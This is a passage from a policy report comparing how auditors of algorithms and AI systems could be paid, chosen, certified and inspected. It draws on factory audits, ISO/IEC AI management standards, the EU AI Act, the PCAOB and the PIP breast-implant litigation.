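Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for breaches of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and found an average of 6.5 per audit. They reported 8% fewer breaches when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

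Short and colleagues had no back-checks like those in Gujarat to establish the true number of violations, so they could not observe false reports directly. They compared audits of the same factory over time to rule out fixed differences between factories. Their interviews also suggested that buyers usually decided who would pay without regard to a factory's record. Bias is therefore a plausible explanation for the 8%, but the evidence is weaker than an experiment's.

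The effect is also much smaller than in Gujarat, possibly because factories rarely chose their auditors, even when they paid them. A lenient auditor could please the factory but still had to satisfy the buyer, who controlled future work.

Training also influenced how many violations auditors reported. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's training courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. That difference is larger than the one linked to payment, so an independent but poorly trained auditor could miss more violations than a well-trained auditor paid by the factory.

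### Rotating auditors

An auditor who returns to the same client may grow friendly with its managers or keep looking in the same places. Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before. They controlled for the number of earlier audits, since factories also fix problems over time, and recommended that auditing companies rotate their staff.

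Rotating staff doesn't change the audit firm's incentives, because the firm still wants to keep the client, but rotating firms does. If Vidlark's auditor must leave after one more year, it expects to lose 0.18 million by being honest instead of 0.9 million, and a penalty above 3.6 million is enough to make honesty the better choice. California, for example, requires companies that report greenhouse gas emissions to change their verifier every six years.

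The evidence from accounting is mixed. American law requires public companies to rotate the lead partner on their audit. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found relatively few benefits, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners notice things their predecessors missed. Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms did not prevent widespread false reporting. Plants still chose the replacement, and a reputation for leniency helped auditors win clients.

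Rotation also loses what an auditor has learned about a client. Raji and colleagues note that an auditor might need considerable time to understand the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform. An auditor in their first month at Vidlark may not know that search suggestions come from a different system than the main feed. Where learning about a client takes a lot of effort, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A single non-renewable term of, say, three years would let the auditor use what they learn without hoping for another contract.

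### HireVue and Pymetrics

The audits that HireVue and Pymetrics commissioned lacked independence in several ways. HireVue chose ORCAA as its auditor and, according to Raji and colleagues, controlled the audit's scope and released the results through its own public relations channels. The researchers who audited Pymetrics let the company help frame their questions and called this approach a "cooperative audit".

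The Pymetrics researchers published their methods, so readers can check those methods for mistakes, which partly makes up for the lack of independence. Readers can't as easily see which questions the company steered the auditors away from. Critics have accused HireVue, for example, of promoting a narrow focus on fairness that distracted from whether its products were valid. An applicant rejected because of a test that is equally inaccurate for everyone would want an auditor to examine validity too.

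The auditors' conclusions may still have been right. In Gujarat, back-checks showed how far the auditors' reports were from the truth. Neither hiring audit had a comparable check, so readers know only that the company had the means to influence the audit. Any bias may have been smaller than in Gujarat, where many auditors apparently didn't take the measurements, but academics and consultants may not be immune to it.

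### Other ways to choose and pay

Raji and colleagues conclude that having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund, has significant benefits. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors of frontier AI less dependent on the companies they examine. Each of the main options has drawbacks.

| Arrangement | How it helps | Main cost or risk |
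|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The client can't reward leniency with another contract | The auditor may lack the right expertise, and the regulator may have interests of its own |
| A pooled fund pays a fixed fee | The client can't withhold or raise the fee | The fee may not cover a complex audit |
| An insurer chooses and pays | The payer loses money if the auditor misses an insured risk | The insurer has little interest in harm that leads to no claims |
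| Readers of the report pay | The auditor's income depends on people who want the truth | Few of those affected can afford it |
| Cooling-off periods limit job changes | An auditor can't expect a job with the client soon afterwards | Fewer experts are available |

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because many auditors could do the same job. More than 30 private firms took part each year, and more firms wanted the assigned work than the researchers needed. By contrast, a regulator might find only three or four teams able to audit Vidlark's recommender, with one already advising Vidlark and another busy. The regulator could pick at random from a shortlist of qualified auditors, but with so few names, Vidlark could guess who was coming and try to win favor with all of them.

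When auditors are paid from a pooled fund, their fee doesn't depend on what they find, but someone still has to set it. Gujarat's flat rate covered the average cost of an audit, so an auditor could lose money on a complicated plant and had a reason to audit it less thoroughly. Algorithmic systems vary far more than plants do, from small hiring tools to platforms with millions of users. Regulators could scale the fee to the size of the system and collect the money through a levy, but firms would then lobby over the levy.

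An insurer that covers Vidlark against lawsuits wants to know about a dangerous fault before it sets the premium, but its interests match the public's only where it might have to pay a claim. If teenagers rarely win damages for eating disorders, the insurer has little reason to pay anyone to count dieting videos. It may also keep the findings to itself, or be lenient with a customer that could move to a competitor. It is uncertain whether insurers will cover AI risks at all, and an insurer that excludes them gains nothing from an audit. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit coverage from frontier AI companies that sell to the state.

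Investors sometimes pay for credit ratings directly. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one charging the companies and the other charging investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies probably had more business at stake. Charging readers suits a small, wealthy group better than parents, who would have little reason to subscribe once somebody else had published the result.

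Cooling-off periods address a different temptation, which is to go easy on a company in the hope of a well-paid job there. Brundage and colleagues want them both for auditors who join companies and for company staff who become auditors, so that new auditors don't examine their own recent work or that of their friends. These periods could do serious harm in a young field, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model presumably learned it at one of the few companies that build them, and a two-year wait would exclude them when their knowledge was most current.

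Brundage and colleagues also recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties and standard terms of engagement, which would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The terms would let a company correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. These measures cost little and require no new institution. But a reader who learns that Vidlark pays the auditor still doesn't know how much this affected the report, and the auditor still risks losing the client.

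When a regulator selects auditors, the danger of influence moves from the auditor to the regulator. A regulator that has come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture, could send lenient auditors to Vidlark. One under political pressure could send hostile auditors to a platform that had annoyed the government. Software that draws names at random, as in Gujarat, prevents officials from choosing the auditor in each case, but they still decide who is on the list, what the fee is and what happens after a bad report. A separate body could do the back-checks, so that Vidlark would have to win over two institutions.

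## How auditors are certified and accredited

Gujarat's software draws auditors' names from a list, and someone has to decide who is competent enough to be on it. Most industries do this by certifying auditors and accrediting the bodies that issue the certificates or carry out the audits.

If Vidlark put "independently certified" on its website, the phrase could mean that one of its staff had passed an exam in AI auditing, that the company had orderly procedures for managing AI, or that someone had examined the recommender itself. The standards below have the prefix ISO/IEC because two international organisations, the ISO and the IEC, publish them jointly.

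| Who or what gets the recognition | Standard or law | What it shows | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | ISO/IEC 17024, for the body that runs the exam | The person met the requirements of the scheme | That they audit well in practice, or are independent of a particular client |
| A certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | It has competent staff, consistent procedures and rules on conflicts of interest | That it reached the right conclusion about a particular firm |
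| A firm | ISO/IEC 42001 | It has a working system for managing its AI | That its AI behaves safely |
| A product | For some high-risk AI in Europe, the EU's AI Act | The version examined met the legal requirements | That later versions or other uses are safe |

### From a standard to a certified firm

ISO and the IEC write standards but don't certify anyone. For AI management, the chain from a standard to a certified firm has four steps:

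1. ISO and the IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 for firms that develop, provide or use AI, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 for the bodies that certify those firms.
2. An accreditation body assesses a certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006.
3. The certification body audits a firm against ISO/IEC 42001 and issues a certificate.
4. The firm shows the certificate to customers, investors or regulators.

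Accreditation bodies include the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States and the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) in the Netherlands. BSI, a British standards and certification company, has accreditation from all three. It announced the British and Dutch accreditations in November 2025 (BSI, 2025) and the American one the following March (BSI, 2026). Two months later it certified Accelleo, a British company that supplies AI to the defence sector (BSI, *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification*, 2026). A customer of Accelleo who knows nothing about BSI can rely on UKAS's judgement of BSI, and UKAS doesn't have to assess Accelleo.

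To build its scheme, UKAS set up a technical committee, hired outside specialists and carried out witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. In a witnessed assessment, the accreditation body's staff watch a certifier audit a real client. Seven certifiers were close to finishing the process in September 2025, and twelve more had applied. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that UKAS has since completed the pilot and still accepts applications. Accreditation is usually voluntary, and a certifier without it can still sell certificates, so a customer needs to check both who certified a firm and who accredited the certifier.

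Accreditation bodies evaluate one another and recognise one another's decisions, which is why a certificate from a British-accredited body can count abroad. The chain therefore ends with peers who check each other. Money also flows up it, since the firm pays the certifier and the certifier pays the accreditation body. Competition between accreditation bodies could make them lenient. EU law limits this, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain: each member state has a single accreditation body, which is a non-profit public authority. (All four work for the German one.)

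### What a management-system certificate covers

ISO (2025) defines an AI management system as the connected elements an organisation uses to set policies and objectives for its AI, along with the processes to achieve them. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement.

To get a certificate, Vidlark would write an AI policy, put a manager in charge of risks to teenagers, list those risks, choose measures against them and record how well the measures worked. It would also write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and defines what the certificate covers.

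*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the rules for certifiers clause by clause. The first audit has two stages. In stage one, auditors typically read the firm's documents and judge whether it is ready. In stage two, they check whether staff do what the documents describe. Smaller surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and a full recertification audit in the third.

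An auditor could complete all of this without opening a teenage account on Vidlark or counting dieting videos. The certificate concerns how Vidlark manages its recommender, and a well-managed company can still build a harmful recommender. Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors are to determine whether the management system has achieved its objectives, so if Vidlark had made its 5% cap an objective, the auditor would have to consider whether Vidlark kept to it. But Vidlark would have chosen the objective, and the auditor would probably look at Vidlark's own figures instead of producing new ones.

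The rules are meant to keep readers from confusing certification of a firm with certification of its product. Each certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the firm to label products, processes or services. A firm may not put the certification mark on a product or suggest that the certifier approved one. If it does, the certifier must act, for example by suspending the certificate. Under the rules, a certification audit is also not an audit of legal compliance.

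A management-system certificate is most useful for things that change slowly, such as who at Vidlark can approve a new ranking and whether anyone investigates complaints from parents. A company with nobody responsible for approvals or complaints would probably take longer to notice a harmful update.

### Competence, time and conflicts of interest

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of management systems in any field, from environmental protection to product quality. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers of AI management. It requires each auditor to have:

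- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- experience from at least ten audit days or three full management-system audits in the previous five years, under the supervision of a more experienced auditor.

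A team must also understand the client's industry, the law on AI, and techniques such as machine learning. If there are signs of serious harm to people, the team must be able to trace them to the part of the management system that failed. Not every member needs all of this knowledge, since few people know both how to train a model and how to audit a company.

One year of work related to AI is a modest requirement. Someone who has spent three years in data protection and one year helping a bank buy chatbots could meet it without having tested a model. That person might be well qualified to check whether Vidlark keeps proper records, but not to design the sample of 450 test accounts that would reveal a change in its recommendations.

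The standard also sets out how to calculate the time an audit must take. A certifier may divide this time among its auditors but may not reduce the total, and it must add time if it has to evaluate how the firm corrected a fault. These rules make it harder to win clients by offering the quick, cheap audits that were common in Gujarat, though certifiers can still compete on daily rates or friendliness.

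To limit conflicts of interest, ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits certifiers from offering advice on management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 bars them from advising certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. If an employee has advised the client, the recognised safeguard is to wait two years before using that person in the audit. In the earlier example, the auditor earned 0.3 million a year from auditing Vidlark and 0.6 million from advising it. The ban on advice would reduce the expected cost of honesty from 2.7 million to 0.9 million. The remaining cost arises because Vidlark still chooses the certifier and pays for the audit.

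Before the audit, the firm must say which confidential information it will withhold, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without that information, the audit can't go ahead until the firm grants access. But the certifier decides what is adequate, and it may lose the firm as a client if it is too strict. Readers of the certificate can't easily judge that decision. They can ask whether the certificate is valid and what it covers, but the audit findings stay confidential unless the firm agrees to release them or the law requires it.

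ISO/IEC 42006 is a standard for audits of AI management systems, though companies may be tempted to use it as a general badge of quality for AI auditors. In ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the British accounting institute's head of technology policy, warns that people sometimes wrongly assume it covers all AI audits. A consultancy that tests hiring software for bias, for example, can't use the standard to show that it does so competently.

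### Exams for individual auditors

ISO/IEC 17024 sets requirements for bodies that certify people. An accreditation body examines how the certification scheme works, while the certification body judges the candidates. According to TRECCERT, a company that certifies individuals, ANAB's accreditation covers whether the assessment reflects the job, whether the exam is secure and reliable, whether the process is impartial, and whether certificate holders must show continued competence.

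TRECCERT obtained this accreditation for its ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor and lead implementer certificates, which it describes as the first in the world for that standard to be accredited by a national accreditation body. PECB, a competitor, says that UKAS accredited its equivalent certificates on 18 August 2026, and claims only to be the first provider UKAS has accredited for them (PECB, 2026). PECB writes of people "implementing and auditing AI systems", although both schemes concern the management of AI.

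A personal certificate gives an employer some evidence that a candidate knows the standard and can apply it to exam questions. TRECCERT offers its certificates online with remote supervision, normally for €699, so candidates don't have to live near an exam centre or work for a large firm. But an exam can't show whether someone would report an embarrassing finding to a client who is about to renew a contract. An exam alone also doesn't qualify anyone to join a certification body's audit team, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires the body to check a candidate's education, work experience and audit experience.

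Certifying individuals also makes it easier to hold them responsible for their conduct, because they can lose their certificates. If a consultancy produces a false report and closes, its owners can start another one under a new name. The auditors who signed the report would find it harder to escape a public record of losing their certificates.

### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for AI products themselves. Providers of high-risk systems must show that each system meets these requirements before selling it. For some systems, they need a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products before sale.

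An organisation that wants this role applies to the notifying authority in its country. The authority checks that the organisation is competent, insured and independent of the providers it will assess, often relying on an accreditation certificate. It then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The organisation can begin work if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if the application relies on evidence other than accreditation.

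Under the Act's own procedure, a notified body reviews the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation. It can examine the data used for training and testing, and must run its own tests if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. If all other reasonable means fail, it can inspect the trained model, including its parameters. This procedure is much closer to a test of the system's behaviour than certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is.

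Few kinds of AI system have to go through it, however.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Date from which the requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the official European standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring, education and most other sensitive uses that the Act lists | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
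| AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, where the product's own law requires outside assessment | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |

Jacobs and colleagues describe in detail how assessments under the EU AI Act work. An AI system that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, yet its provider assesses it without a notified body. HireVue, for example, would not need one to sell such a tool in Europe. The Act's list of high-risk systems doesn't include social platforms' recommenders, so Vidlark wouldn't need one for its recommender either, though European law requires other audits of very large platforms.

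Providers of biometric systems must use a notified body unless they fully apply official standards or specifications, in which case they can assess themselves. Delays in issuing these standards and specifications therefore keep outside assessment compulsory, and publishing them could lead to fewer third-party assessments.

Amendments to the AI Act postponed the obligations to the dates in the table. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines. Legislators had set the original dates before the standards were finished or enough assessors were available. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the unexpectedly heavy burden on companies partly to delays in writing those standards and in setting up national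 assessment systems.

The amendments also make it easier to become a notified body. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an organisation can now submit a single application to be designated under both the AI Act and the law for a particular kind of product. Some bodies already designated under product laws may temporarily assess high-risk AI while they wait for designation under the AI Act. These changes should reduce queues, but a body with expertise in lifts, for example, may know little about machine learning. Jacobs and colleagues question whether procedures designed for other products are suitable for AI.

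The amendments may reduce the number of systems that need assessment. They narrow the definition of a safety component to AI that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. They also remove machinery from the products whose AI components must meet the full set of high-risk rules. The narrower definition lets providers of harmless features avoid an expensive assessment, but it relies heavily on the purpose they state.

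### The British roadmap

In September 2025 the British government considered how to improve the quality of private AI auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of that market.

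ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) summarises the three approaches the roadmap weighed. One was to recognise individuals, either by certifying them after training or by having a regulated professional body register those who met its standards. This would help clients judge an audit firm's staff and give auditors a career path. But few suitable qualifications existed, and the government thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body.

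Another option was to certify particular processes. A firm that tests the accuracy of AI models could obtain a certificate for performance testing, and another could get one for bias audits. This would show clients more precisely what a firm can do, but methods for AI were changing quickly, so fixed standards might soon be out of date. The government also compared the idea with the approval of cybersecurity products, where cost and delay had deterred many firms.

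The remaining approach was for UKAS to accredit whole firms. This would build on international standards and an existing institution, but few relevant standards were available. According to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, the government chose to start with a framework for certifying professionals and to treat process certification and accreditation as longer-term goals.

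Accreditation nevertheless produced results first in one narrow area, the certification of AI management systems. UKAS accredited BSI to do this work within three months of the roadmap, because the standards for it already existed. Testing how an AI system affects people is harder to standardise, so management certificates may become common long before clients can find an auditor accredited to test those effects.

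In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to develop the profession, led by BCS, the British computing institute. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists its tasks, which include a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills and an account of the information auditors need from clients. The consortium will initially run for one year. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, says AI auditing is likely to be the starting point for professional certification.

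By September, work on the code and the framework was under way, but techUK's *One year on* (2026) still described a field with no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The founding members include BSI and UKAS, which earn money from certification and accreditation. Their experience is useful, but they have an interest in concluding that the market needs more of both. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and has no such business, is also a founding member. It supports making AI assurance a profession, and in *Going pro?* (2025) it and the Center for Democracy and Technology published seven recommendations for doing so.

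### Enron and the accounting oversight board

Certification and accreditation mostly concern whether an auditor is fit to begin work. Since 2002, American financial auditing has also had a public body that inspects completed audits.

The large accounting firms used to review one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean report around the time that Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used complex partnerships to keep debts off its accounts. Andersen had approved those accounts while earning about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. Neither the qualifications of Andersen's accountants nor peer review had prevented this.

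Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Public companies and brokers must pay fees that fund most of the board's work, so it doesn't depend on voluntary payments from the auditors it inspects.

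An accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board before it can audit a company whose shares trade on American exchanges. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and firms with 1 to 100 at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly those with a higher risk of error, then read the working papers and question the team to check whether the auditors collected enough evidence to support their opinion.

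The board can fine firms, bar individuals from the profession and cancel a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after hundreds of staff had shared answers to compulsory training tests and the firm had misled investigators. Schemes that certify AI auditors by exam could face similar cheating.

### Whether inspections improved audits

Measuring the board's effect is difficult because the same law made other changes, such as banning auditors from selling many additional services to the companies they audit. Better audits after 2002 could therefore have several causes.

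In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign companies that sell shares in the United States but use auditors at home. He compared auditors that the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could inspect with those it could not, since several governments had blocked inspections in their countries. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These differences did not exist before inspections began.

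Because the comparison isn't randomised, other differences between countries that admit inspectors and those that don't could explain the result, but the absence of a difference beforehand makes this less likely. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after the inspection regime began, which suggests that investors considered the audited figures more credible.

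In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox counted more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 clients that stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). The auditors that left tended to be of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor that they might not survive. Registration and inspection seem to have discouraged weak auditors from continuing and made others more careful.

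Two decades of oversight haven't made auditing reliable everywhere. Inspectors found at least one serious deficiency in the evidence for the auditor's opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board concentrates on risky audits, so these figures don't represent all audits, and weak evidence doesn't mean that the client's accounts were wrong.

Auditors can also game the inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG in the United States obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from current and former board employees. They then reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An inspector of algorithm auditors would also need to keep secret which audits it plans to inspect.

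A similar board for algorithms could read the working papers from an audit of Vidlark and check how the auditor chose the sample. But it would have fewer standards to judge the work against, because algorithm auditors have few equivalents of the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors follow, which took decades to develop.

### Arguments for and against certifying auditors

Algorithm auditors had debated this before most of these standards existed. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, drew on interviews with ten leading practitioners as well as the survey. It recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of key findings, and the direct involvement of the people most likely to be harmed. It was more cautious about auditors themselves, proposing formal evaluation and "potentially" accreditation.

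The main argument for certification is that most clients can't judge an auditor's competence. Buyers of algorithmic systems face the same information problem, and it can likewise drive careful auditors out of the market. In the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, better-trained teams reported more violations, so differences in skill can affect what an audit finds.

How much certification helps depends on how well the exam distinguishes competent auditors from incompetent ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 people who call themselves AI auditors are competent. An exam that passes 90% of the competent and 30% of the others certifies 66 people, of whom 54, or 82%, are competent. If the exam instead covers outdated methods and passes 60% of each group, it certifies 60 people, of whom 36 are competent. That is 60%, the same proportion as in the original group, and 24 competent auditors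 are left without certification.

Certifying auditors too early in a field's development can entrench flawed methods. For example, auditors preparing for an exam might learn to check only the average share of dieting videos in teenagers' feeds, and so miss the worst-affected teenagers. Once training companies, certifiers and thousands of certificate holders have invested in a method, they have reasons to defend it. Frequent revisions to the exam help, but each one costs money and makes old certificates less informative.

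Certification also lets authorities punish auditors by withdrawing it. If an auditing firm makes a profit of 1 million a year from work that requires accreditation, a five-year ban costs it 5 million, even if it has little money to pay a fine. In the earlier Vidlark example, that loss would be enough to make honesty more profitable if the chance of exposure were 20%, but far too little if it were 5%.

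Sanctions depend on someone checking auditors' work. In Gujarat, the threat of losing certification did not stop auditors from reporting false readings under the old rules. A regulator with a limited budget might do more good by repeating a sample of audits than by adding questions to a certification exam.

Another objection is that certification favours large firms. Suppose that accreditation costs a firm 100,000 a year in fees and paperwork. A consultancy with five clients must recover 20,000 from each, while one with 500 clients needs only 200 from each. The rules on experience can have a similar effect. Until the end of 2027, ISO/IEC 42006 lets people qualify as team leaders through audits of information security instead of AI management. This is sensible while few people have audited AI management, but it gives an advantage to companies that already certify information security.

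Large firms have advantages, such as being able to survive the loss of one client. In accounting, however, four firms now audit most of the largest American companies. A regulator may hesitate to ban one of them because clients would have few alternatives, which weakens the threat of losing certification. Lower certification fees for small auditors and certificates for a single kind of test would make it easier for specialists to enter the market.

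The most serious objection is that requiring certification would exclude people who would never apply for it. *Gender Shades* and investigations by ProPublica and the *Wall Street Journal* revealed important facts about algorithms, though none was done by licensed auditors. A parents' group that collects recordings of its children's feeds may notice clips that mock fat people before a certified auditor looks for them. If a law allowed only certified auditors to examine platforms, it would shut out the people who have the fewest ties to the industry and sometimes know the most about the harm. Companies could also dismiss accurate findings because the person who made them had no certificate.

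This objection rules out a general licence to investigate algorithms, but not certification for particular tasks. A regulator has good reason to require proof of competence and security from someone who will read Vidlark's exposure logs, or whose report will count as evidence that the platform obeyed the law. It has no comparable reason to require it from someone who runs test accounts and publishes the results, because others can repeat and judge that work. Certified auditors could also be required to consider evidence from journalists, researchers and parents, and to explain in their reports why they rejected any of it.

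## What testing and inspection in medicine show

Drug companies know far more about their products than patients do, and patients often can't tell from their own recovery whether a drug helped. Governments therefore require evidence before a drug goes on sale, inspect some of the places that make it, and collect reports of harm afterwards. Medical devices, hospitals and laboratories also have outside checks. Some of these checks have failed badly, and courts and researchers have documented in detail how they failed.

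### How drug approval works

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a drug pays for and runs the trials, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what they must show. Since 1962 the law has required evidence that a drug is safe and substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that it works. A company therefore can't pick a criterion it already knows its drug will meet. In a typical late-stage trial, volunteers are randomly assigned to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment, so the company also can't reserve the drug for the healthiest volunteers.

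A drug company knows how many of its trials failed, but for a long time doctors did not. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the published versions. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look successful. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

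Trial registration is meant to prevent companies from dropping a disappointing result or switching to a more flattering one. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients, and American law has required public registration of most drug trials since 2007. The entry states the trial's main outcome, so someone who compares it with the published article can detect a change.

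FDA inspectors can detect invented data, which neither a good trial design nor a registry reveals. They visit some of the clinics in a trial and compare the company's figures with patients' medical records. Their findings don't always reach doctors. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), Charles Seife traced 57 published trials in which inspectors had found serious problems at a site. Only 3 of the 78 resulting articles mentioned the problems.

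Even an honest trial can miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including a single case. After approval, companies must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report directly, so the company isn't the only one that hears about problems. But most reactions go unreported, and reports are a poor way to detect that a drug causes an illness that is already common. A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack while taking the painkiller Vioxx would have had little reason to blame the drug. Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial with a placebo group showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

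### What TÜV Rheinland missed at PIP

European governments approve drugs themselves, but they leave the certification of risky medical devices to notified bodies, which the AI Act now also relies on. The maker of a device hires the notified body and needs its certificate to sell the device with the CE mark. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body.

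TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval three times, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. In 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design and issued a certificate 19 days after PIP submitted the file. The design specified silicone gel from the supplier Nusil, but PIP had been filling implants with an unauthorised gel since October 2002. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP's implants.

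TÜV's auditors reviewed PIP's procedures and visited its purchasing department repeatedly between November 2004 and February 2009. They missed that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 of these implants. PIP deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from its database but did not falsify the Nusil figures. Asking Nusil how much it had delivered would have confirmed the problem. A surprise visit would also have exposed it, because PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

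TÜV argued in court that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought many raw materials and an auditor would have had to separate the gel for these implants from the rest and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV also said that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, TÜV Rheinland says its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. The defence has some merit, because an auditor with no suspicions can't reconcile every material a factory buys. But gel is the main ingredient of a gel implant, and an auditor could easily notice a year with no purchases of it.

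The auditors did notice other faults. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a companion ruling, describes serious and recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling. The auditors played these down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. Most of them worked for TÜV's French subsidiary, which had grown steadily closer to PIP and set the fee that PIP paid TÜV.

The French medicines agency discovered the substitution when it inspected PIP in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and health authorities in several countries advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. Courts later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

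### Ten years of litigation

PIP had no money left, so women and distributors sued TÜV. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. TÜV paid 5.8 million euros to 1,700 women, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the ruling two years later, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015). German courts rejected a similar claim. CMS's *PIP case ECJ clarifies scope of notified body's responsibilities* explains that Germany's highest civil court then asked the European Court of Justice what a notified body owes to patients.

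The European court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a maker's business records, but must take all necessary steps if there is evidence that a device may break the rules. The Cour de cassation applied this ruling in 2018, when it overturned the decision in TÜV's favour and sent the case to Paris (Jones Day, *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, 2019).

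French appeal courts still disagreed. In January 2021 the Versailles court cleared TÜV, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). A month later the Aix-en-Provence court found TÜV liable in another case and called this the first such finding by an appeal court (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). It awarded 3,000 euros each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In May the Paris court also found TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006.

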